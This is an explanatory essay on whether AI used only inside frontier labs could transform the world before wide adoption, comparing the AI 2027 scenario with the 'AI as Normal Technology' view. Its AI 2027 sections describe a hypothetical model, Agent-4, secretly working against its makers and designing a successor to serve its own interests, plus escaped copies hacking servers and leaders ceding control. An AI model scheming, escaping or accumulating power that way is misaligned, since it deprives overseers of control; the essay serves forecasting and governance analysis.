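# Whether AI used only inside the labs that build it could transform the world before wide adoption

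## What internal deployment, diffusion and "transformative" mean

Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Their staff work with new models before any customer can, and a lab may decide never to sell a particular model. Forecasters disagree about how much could follow from this internal use. Some think AI that works mainly inside the labs could change the course of history by speeding up AI research and giving whoever controls it a lead over everyone else, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Others, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their essay and newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that a technology changes the world only as people and organisations adopt it, which takes years or decades.

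Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January and gives no outsider access. Thousands of copies run in the lab's data centres day and night. They write code, run experiments and analyse the results, and the lab uses the findings to train a better model, which takes over the work. By December the lab's best system is far ahead of anything on the market, and no hospital, bank or school has used it. To say whether the world has changed by then, we need to define what counts as change. Whether the scenario is possible depends on what the lab needed from outside during the year.

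### Internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The term can also cover a lab's continued in-house use of a model after putting it on sale.

Some in-house use before release is unavoidable, because labs have to test a model before customers get it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024, partly to do safety research. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Stix and colleagues could find only a handful of such cases, because labs publish very little about what they run internally.

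Two incentives could lengthen the interval or make it permanent. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers a lab employs, and a model that could do their job might give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling access could look small by comparison. Keeping the model secret also prevents rivals from buying access and using it in their own research.

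Stix and colleagues describe AI as a winner-takes-all market, drawing on the economics in the International AI Safety Report. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query costs a few cents, so the leader can serve a very large market cheaply. But this is a weak argument for keeping AI inside a lab, because a lab captures a market by selling to it. Withholding AI makes sense only if the lab expects to gain more from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, than from the customers it turns away. At least one company has planned this way. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. It would presumably keep whatever it builds on the way inside the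 company. The established labs were competing to release models quickly when Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025.

The model a lab uses internally may also differ from the one it sells. Researchers experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with harmful requests because the lab has not trained them to refuse. An in-house system could have access to the company's code, training data and computing hardware, access that no customer's copy would have.

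### Release, deployment and diffusion

A lab releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, whether they are the general public or a few chosen customers. It deploys a model when it puts the model to use anywhere, including in its own offices. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into regular, productive use, which a lab cannot bring about alone.

A lab that adds a new model to its chatbot can make it available to hundreds of millions of people the same day, but many of them may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI built a switch into GPT-5 that picks the model automatically. This change worked quickly because users didn't have to do anything new, whereas much of what Narayanan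 and Kapoor mean by diffusion requires people to rearrange their work.

Headline adoption figures can hide how people use AI. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors used AI, but the count included software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, against 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which a capability comes to have effects into four stages. Developers build a model, someone turns it into a product, individuals learn to use the product well, and organisations and sometimes laws change around it. The last stage often requires many parties to coordinate.

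A lab is an organisation too, and its staff have to go through most of these stages when they hand work to a model. People who hope for quick internal gains are therefore relying partly on the belief that labs adopt AI faster than anyone else. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who long worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended that belief to the labs' suppliers in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Cotra proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, could keep copying themselves if every human died. An AI that could run a power plant does not count towards this standard while humans still run the plant. But Cotra doubted that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities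 existed, and called the question an open research problem. AI could therefore spread through the chain of firms that make AI and hardly anywhere else, which would be a middle case between adoption in one company and adoption across the whole economy.

### Three meanings of "transformative"

Much of the literature takes its definition of "transformative AI" from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*: AI that sets off a transition at least as momentous as the one that farming or industry once brought. Because that leaves a great deal to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would suffice:

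- AI able to do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which in the end becomes the main driver of such a transition;
- AI able to do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or jobs earning more than half of the world's wages;
- a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is itself the main driver.

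"Transformative" sometimes describes what AI can do and sometimes what happens as a result. The LessWrong entry *Transformative AI* defines the term by effects on the economy, state power and security, whereas "AGI" and "superintelligence" name capabilities. Cotra's forecasts moved the term back towards capability. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a conversation with Filan (2021), Cotra set the threshold at a tenfold acceleration of growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. But Cotra was trying to date the arrival of a single trained model that would cause this acceleration *if* many copies of it were at work everywhere. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra said the systems would have to produce growth of 20 to 30% a year if their makers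 sold them freely and buyers used them wherever it was profitable. Cotra added that the makers might instead use them for other purposes, such as military advantage, and then the growth might never fully appear.

By that test, the model in the January example could be transformative while it was still inside a locked data centre. Two people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether AI has transformed anything. It helps to distinguish between a leap in capability, a shift in power, and a change in how people produce goods, stay healthy and live.

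A leap in capability is the easiest of these to imagine without diffusion, because by definition it happens in the lab. By 2022, Cotra had also moved in this direction, lowering the bar for the first transformative systems from doing most of the work of remote employees and scientists to doing most of the work of programming and AI research. Cotra reasoned that if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI that could transform the economy, a system that made AI research ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. Economic transformation remained the goal, but its date now depended mostly on when AI could do this research inside the labs.

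A shift in power means that some company, state or AI system can now prevail over others that could previously resist it. The governance scholar Allan Dafoe included such shifts in 2018 when he defined transformative AI by "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) also covers them in a scheme that distinguishes three levels of transformative AI. Every level involves practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources at its disposal. "Narrowly transformative" AI brings such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. The comparison suggests that power can shift with very little diffusion, since only a few states have ever held these weapons. Some diffusion still occurred, because governments built the bomb with an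 industrial effort, used it and let the world know they had it. A model that only does research must likewise be turned into a weapon, a cyberattack or a dominant business before it can give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all rivals.

The claim is hardest to defend for production, health and daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "transformative AI" for change broad enough to reach most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative AI" for change that is also extreme enough to sharply alter measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. That is a very high bar. When Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the transition after the industrial revolution was larger than anything else on the chart, including the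 Black Death and both world wars. A lab cannot move such measures through internal use alone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also point out that there is no clear evidence that any single technology has ever moved them so far. Clusters of technologies did, possibly in interaction with other social factors. They allow that AI may be an exception, because it is a method that yields a whole cluster of technologies.

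Two versions of the claim could still hold. In the first, Karnofsky's AI scientists stay inside the lab while their inventions go out into the world. A company could keep its model secret and sell a drug the model designed. The drug would still need trials, factories and doctors willing to prescribe it, so the world would have to adopt what AI invents even if it didn't adopt AI itself. In the second, events inside a lab settle what kind of future people get, long before they get it. Open Philanthropy says in a footnote to its charts that it does not expect the full effects of AI within a few decades, only that developments in those decades might "lock in" the effects. It compares this to the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it still lay ahead. But steam engines had been pumping water out of British mines for nearly a century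 by 1810, so any lock-in by then came after a good deal of diffusion.

### Diffusion as input and as channel

The wider economy could matter to the January example at two points. While the lab is building its systems, it may need things that only the outside world can supply: chips, electricity, data from real use, and revenue to pay for computing. Diffusion is then an input to AI progress. Once the systems exist, their effects still have to reach people through firms, clinics, armies and households, so diffusion is also the channel for those effects.

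*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement the two camps published in Asterisk in late 2025, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe that a lab can develop this in isolation. They think development will require a feedback loop with the real world, which will limit the pace. *AI 2027* expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Both sides agree that at least AI's productive effects will come as it diffuses across society.

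They also agreed that very rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and potentially catastrophic. This is consistent with the view in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed, because a lab that uses a model for its own research has deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to prevent explosive improvement.

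Diffusion can matter in one of its two roles without mattering in the other. A lab might depend heavily on customers for money and still gain great power before most industries had changed how they work. Or investors might pay for its chips, so that it needed nothing from customers, and it might produce a superintelligence that farms and hospitals took decades to absorb. Evidence that OpenAI needs its subscribers therefore doesn't support the claim that adoption is slow, and we can't infer much from slow adoption in medicine about whether a lab can keep improving its models.

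### Where the disagreement comes from

The idea of AI improving itself dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same in turn. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His argument involves neither customers nor factories. He goes directly from the ability to design a better machine to the machine's existence, and much of the later dispute is about the steps in between.

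The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in late 2008, in blog posts that make up most of a book they later published. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local take-off in which one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected many developers to improve their systems by building on each other's advances, so that even very fast growth would spread across the economy. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, record an in-person rematch in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014.

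The central issue was what the two called locality, meaning how far advances stay with whoever makes them. Countries offer a test of it. If knowledge helps produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should keep pulling further ahead of the others. It does not, largely because ideas cross borders. An AI project's ideas might leak in the same way, or the project might keep them to itself. This argument is about know-how spreading between developers, which can happen without any ordinary person or business adopting AI.

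Part of Hanson's case assumed that computer copies of human brains would come before advanced AI, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the AI researcher Paul Christiano then took over the gradualist case, reviving some of Hanson's arguments in 2018 and adding new ones. Christiano still put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

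## The case that AI used only inside labs could be decisive

Later writers who share I. J. Good's conclusion have broken the argument for an intelligence explosion into steps and put dates and speeds on them. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. AI systems take over the programming in AI research, and then the rest of the work, including the choice of what to try next.
2. Research accelerates, because a lab can run hundreds of thousands of copies of a good researcher, all working faster than people and without rest.
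3. The accelerated research produces superintelligence, which surpasses people at politics, engineering and war as well as at AI research.
4. The lab and its government use the superintelligence on the rest of the world, with effects that rivals and the public cannot undo.

Before superintelligence exists, only the lab building it has to change how it works. Using it outside the lab would require other people's cooperation, but a small number of officials and officers might be enough.

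Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He put most weight on the automation of AI research, which he thought would set off the other changes he predicted even if AI could not yet do most other jobs. He estimated that labs would soon be able to run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers, who could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A shortage of compute for experiments would hold them back, but he still expected research to go about ten times faster. He also predicted that the United States would have some form of national AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He didn't expect businesses to keep up, because fitting half-capable models into a company takes tedious work, and he thought models able to join a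 company like a remote colleague might arrive before that work was finished.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, also used to work at OpenAI, bases its case on AI speeding up research. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names recursive self-improvement as the biggest disagreement between the two sides. The group expected this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that present-day estimates of what AI can't do would no longer matter. If AI speeds up research only modestly, most of the group's other predictions lose their support.

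### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, tells the story month by month. Its five authors, including Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They consider their account of 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and they think this stage could plausibly run about five times slower or faster.

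The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. Most stages of the story have a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without. The multiplier allows for time spent waiting for experiments but leaves out growth in compute, which normally accounts for about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress about fivefold. A high multiplier does not mean that progress can continue indefinitely. If human researchers would run out of improvements to find after ten years, a lab with a multiplier of 100 would run out in about five weeks.

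The scenario gives the multipliers up to Agent-4. Those for Agent-5 come from the supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assigns them to the milestones OpenBrain reaches in November and December 2027.

| Model | Who can use it | Speed-up of algorithmic research | How long the public waits | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 (2025) | Everyone | No figure | No wait | The model itself |
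| Agent-1 (late 2025) | Staff, then the public from early 2026 | 1.5×, later 2× | A few months | The model, though a gap is opening |
| Agent-2 (January 2027) | A small circle of staff and a few dozen US officials; China steals it in February | 3× | About six months, for rival labs' versions | Very little |
| Agent-3 (March 2027) | Staff; close allies get limited access in August | 4×, then 10× in June and 25× in August | Four months, for the weaker Agent-3-mini | OpenBrain's announcement that it has achieved AGI |
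| Agent-4 (September 2027) | Staff, under a joint committee with the government from October | 50× | No public version | A memo that a whistleblower leaks in October |
| Agent-5 (November 2027) | Staff; from December also leading members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders | 250×, then 2,000× in December | About a month for small AIs of its design; until mid-2028 for the model itself | Its products, but not its aims |

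In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues 2025), OpenBrain tends to release models when competitors catch up. Agent-1 goes on sale after rivals match Agent-0, and Agent-3-mini after they approach the level of Agent-2. OpenBrain's official reason for withholding Agent-2 is its safety team's finding that an escaped copy might be able to hack into other servers and survive there, but its leaders mainly want the model for research. A footnote explains that safety researchers had long worried most about AI that automates AI research inside a company, because people outside would lose track of its progress. OpenBrain uses this worry to justify telling the public less.

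Between March and July 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 4 to 10, so the company makes between 16 and 40 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in four months, which is a short wait for a product. The public's picture of AI therefore goes out of date faster, even though OpenBrain is no slower to release products.

Officials are also slow to grasp this. They can dismiss a doubling or tripling of research speed as the equivalent of hiring good assistants, and the White House becomes alarmed only in August. It then draws up plans to seize the data centres of trailing companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. In October a memo leaks with evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. The government joins company leaders on an oversight committee, and the scenario splits into two endings depending on what the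 committee decides.

In the "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 spends December advising the most senior people in Washington, who come to depend on it. *AI 2027* describes that month as probably the last in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. The public gets Agent-5 about half a year later. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and humans stay in control, though perhaps only a few of them. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that if a lab aligns its AI, power by default goes to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch.

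AI also spreads widely outside the lab in this scenario. By the end of 2027, Agent-3-mini has been on sale for five months, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers, and a tenth of Americans count an AI as a close friend. But the loss of control happens because the makers of one model and a small number of powerful users rely heavily on it, so the scenario requires adoption in only a very few places.

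The supplement shows how uncertain the timing is. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a superhuman coder, an AI that codes 30 times as fast as a lab's best engineer and runs in 30 times as many copies as the lab has researchers. They guess how long human researchers alone would take to reach each further milestone, then adjust for how much AI would speed up the research. People would probably take about four years to build an AI that matches the best researchers at everything. With AI speeding up the work by a factor that climbs from 5 to 25, it takes about four months. The two remaining steps to superintelligence would take people 19 and 95 years, but the 80% range for the last one runs from 2.4 years to a million. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the scenario, with an 80% range from June 2027 to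 after 2100. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

### What the authors forecast now

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI when the scenario came out was 2028, and Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were 2031. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast case. By late 2025 the three medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033. That December the group's new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

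In 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The group now tracks an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple way to estimate the date. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding in the labs, subtracts one, and assumes that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts the speed-up at 2 now and 20 for the automated coder, and assumes that the result doubles every five months. It would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. Halstead is more cautious, giving a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.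 All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it.

By late November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI better than any human expert, above 50%. His opponent in the debate, the researcher Ege Erdil, put it at around 20%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a less demanding milestone, fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028. It puts the chance a bit below 30%, almost double the author's earlier figure.

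The group has also compared its scenario with actual events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The August update gave 70 to 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are combined. It judged the early-2026 chapter on automated coding very accurate, and a chapter in which China pools its AI companies wrong.

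These averages hide a weak result on the prediction most important to the argument. After the February grading, the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, AI's boost to AI research had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. Part of the shortfall arose because they had overestimated the boost labs were already getting when the story began. Still, the aggregate score is weak evidence for the feedback loop, because AI could advance at three-quarters of the predicted pace for ordinary reasons, such as bigger data centres, without the loop having started.

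### Three adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, citing settings such as hospitals and courts, where mistakes have serious consequences and institutions are careful. The AI Futures Project replies in part that many doctors and lawyers have taken up chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It also argues, more radically, that such institutions hardly matter at first. Most of its case for AI's importance concerns adoption by the labs themselves, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military.

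The group thinks that labs have almost no adoption lag. Few regulations govern how a lab uses AI in its own research, whereas a maker of medical software may have to satisfy a regulator before a hospital can use its product. Lab staff are exceptionally good at working with AI, and they can use the newest model as soon as it runs, without waiting for a release or negotiating a purchase. The group cites press reports of how Anthropic uses its own technology, and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be its use to speed up AI research. This is good evidence that labs are eager to use AI in their own work, but much weaker evidence of how much it speeds up their research.

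Suppose an intelligence explosion takes one year and a hospital needs ten years to adopt a new system. The hospital will have changed little by the end of that year whether or not the explosion happens, so we can't use its adoption rate to judge if one is under way.

The argument is less convincing for the other two adopters, the government and the military. The group cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. That figure includes officials who use a chatbot to tidy up letters, and they rely on AI far less than a cabinet that can't work without Agent-5. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in a single month of 2025, more than a year before anything similar happens in the scenario. But signing contracts is quicker than integrating AI, and even in the scenario, bureaucracy and procurement rules are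 still slowing the department's integration in late 2026.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to speed up its own adoption by government, because labs with superintelligence can use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. Fast government adoption would then be partly a result of success inside the lab, so surveys of civil servants today can do little to confirm it or rule it out.

### What the view does not claim

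Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen accept that AI is a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. In the Asterisk statement, they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that when AI automates one part of the research process, other parts become bottlenecks, so research as a whole speeds up, but not dramatically. Before AI gets close to strong AGI, they also expect industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they build new workflows and come to trust the systems. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens once AI can do every part of the research, because then no human step remains to slow it down.

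With this concession, the lab-first view is consistent with AI's gradual effects on the economy so far, which critics often cite against it. The concession also makes the view hard to test early. Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

The view does not require a sudden jump either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expected automation to increase gradually, rather than jump at a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project replied that its models contain no discontinuities, since even a curve that grows faster than exponentially is continuous. It compared such a curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Someone outside the lab who hears about progress only twice a year may find it hard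 to tell such a curve from a jump.

In AI 2027, superintelligence does not remove every delay. The scenario acknowledges higher barriers in industry, especially where AI needs robots and refitted factories. Even in mid-2028, when Agent-5 is on sale and new medicines arrive every week, drugs move through the US regulator at a speed that is unprecedented but still "excruciatingly slow".

### What the chain depends on

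The argument depends on extra research labour making up for shortages of other inputs. *AI 2027* already makes a large allowance for these shortages. A superhuman coder writes code roughly 100 times faster, but research goes only about five times faster because somebody still has to wait for experiments and decide what to run next. In its scenario for September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, yet together they make research only 50 times faster. If compute for experiments is scarcer than *AI 2027* assumes, the true speedup could be much lower.

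Skill at AI research must also turn into skill at everything else. OpenBrain does not explicitly train Agent-5 in most other fields, but the model can teach itself to exceed human experts from easily available materials. The scenario depends on this being true of politics and military strategy, where answers are hard to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland's million-year upper estimate applies to this step of the argument. The AI Futures Project's general defence is that AI can become at least as good as people at learning from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so no law of nature requires the two decades that engineers have spent on self-driving cars.

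In the meantime, the lab still depends on outside resources. In 2026 OpenBrain takes in $35 billion and spends $40 billion on compute, and it later pays people billions to record themselves doing long tasks. Lifland expects a faster take-off than the group's model predicts, mainly because he thinks AI will automate chip design, chip production and parts of the wider economy, so some of the acceleration would come from outside the lab.

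The leading company also needs to be well ahead of its competitors. OpenBrain is months ahead of its American rivals, but several real companies were competing for first place at the start of 2026, as the group acknowledged in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In that scenario, two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. A company with such a small lead would find it difficult to keep a model like Agent-2 off the market for half a year, because its customers could soon buy something similar elsewhere.

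Finally, the people with the authority to stop the process have to let it continue. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, so the race ending would not have happened if two members had voted the other way. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

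## The case that AI changes the world only through wide adoption

Two pairs of writers doubt, for largely independent reasons, that the decisive events could happen inside a lab. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and organisations absorb any general-purpose technology slowly, and that better AI will not change this. Ege Erdil (Kokotajlo's opponent in the November 2026 debate) and Matthew Barnett think AI could eventually make the economy grow ten times faster than it does today. They expect most of this growth to come from AI taking over ordinary jobs in many industries, with research playing a small part.

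### From method to organisational change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In a talk of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example of each stage of this process, a way to measure its progress, and the things that limit its speed.

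| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a tool helps its users | Unreliability, the last mile of development, and the need to learn from use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
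| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Law shows the gap between a method and a product. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from the exam, and somebody must check any brief written by a model that sometimes invents cases. Products must also handle unusual situations, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades. Safety is another obstacle. According to the magazine Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospitals' trials of AI that predicts conditions such as sepsis, and these tools often fail in real use.

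The last stage is the hardest to predict. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they reorganised their factories around them. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason to expect modest gains in their September 2025 guide to the essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Earlier technologies have already sped up much of the work that software can easily speed up, so the tasks AI takes over are often not the ones slowing a process down. Competition may also cancel out the gains in some fields. For instance, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

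Surveys from 2026 show a wide gap between having access to AI and benefiting much from it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI, though the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Narayanan had made a similar point with figures from August 2024, when about 40% of US adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The profit figure comes closest to measuring the last stage, but it could miss real gains because competition can force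 companies to pass savings on to customers.

### Why faster progress would not change the timetable

Some readers moved towards Narayanan and Kapoor's view after GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. The two thought this was a mistake, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is therefore evidence for or against their thesis.

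Suppose labs need two years to invent a new AI method, and an industry then needs another 28 to build products, train staff and rewrite its rules. If labs could invent the method overnight, the industry would still need 28 years. On this reasoning, the thesis holds however fast AI methods improve. To shorten the process much, AI would also have to speed up the later stages, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think greater capability will remove the barriers there.

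Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Even a highly capable model needs somebody to give it access to a bank's accounts or permission to prescribe drugs. Since benefits and risks arise at deployment, society has many opportunities to intervene, so they worry less about how fast the labs are moving.

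But they write that these limits "are (and should be)" external, and describe their thesis as both a prediction and a prescription. If a government gave a new model control of its weapons or its budget, it would be ignoring the prescription, and the prediction would be less reliable. The lab-first scenarios depend on somebody doing this, as senior officials do with Agent-5 in *AI 2027*.

Misuse also falls outside the argument about slow adoption. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that their case on jobs depends on the speed of diffusion, but that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They recommend spreading defences across society because they doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities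 scarce when they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. A lab or state that used an unreleased model to attack a rival could also skip most of the stages in the table.

### Self-improvement and superintelligence

Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, was surprised that the essay hardly mentioned recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor explained in the guide that they do not think it leads to superintelligence. They argued that outside bottlenecks, such as the need to learn from real use, limit both building and deploying powerful AI, and would still limit a system that redesigns itself. In September 2025 they also thought the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and suspected that the community was worse than other sciences at finding new paradigms.

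Narayanan and Kapoor also question the goal of superintelligence, which they regard as either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think human ability comes largely from tools and accumulated knowledge, so they compare AI with trained people who use computers and often AI. They then ask how far a machine could surpass such people at a given task.

Narayanan distinguishes several kinds of limit on human performance. He believes most tasks are unlike chess, where the limit is computation and a machine that can search more positions far outperforms people. In writing, he thinks the limit is intrinsic to the task, so there may be little room to improve on the best human work. In medical research the limit is knowledge, and even a more intelligent reader of existing papers cannot deduce the result of a trial that nobody has run.

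Narayanan and Kapoor predicted on this basis that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the best accuracy possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that their claim concerned forecasting error, not biology. Some error cannot be removed with the data available at the time, and they think good teams with modest tools already remove most of the rest.

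These predictions are useful because people can test them. But even if both hold, AI could still transform a lab's research. The labs' plans depend on the number and speed of AI workers as well as their quality, so many fast copies that only matched the best human researchers could be enough if the lab's other inputs kept up.

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Elsewhere they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. The footnote is hard to reconcile with their statement that self-improvement is not a crux for them. If outside limits would hold no matter how good AI became, achieving self-improvement should hardly affect their confidence. Since they say it would, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are relevant to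 their thesis.

### Where the economic value lies

Erdil and Barnett instead start from how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to past growth, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Roughly half of that came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. About 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after accounting for more labour and capital.

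The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 of those points to privately funded R&D. Public R&D makes up about a quarter of R&D spending but may benefit the rest of the economy more than private R&D does. Erdil and Barnett therefore credit it with another 0.2 points, using a 2023 estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. That brings R&D to about 0.4 points out of 1.9, or roughly a fifth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of knowledge between firms account for much of the rest of productivity growth.

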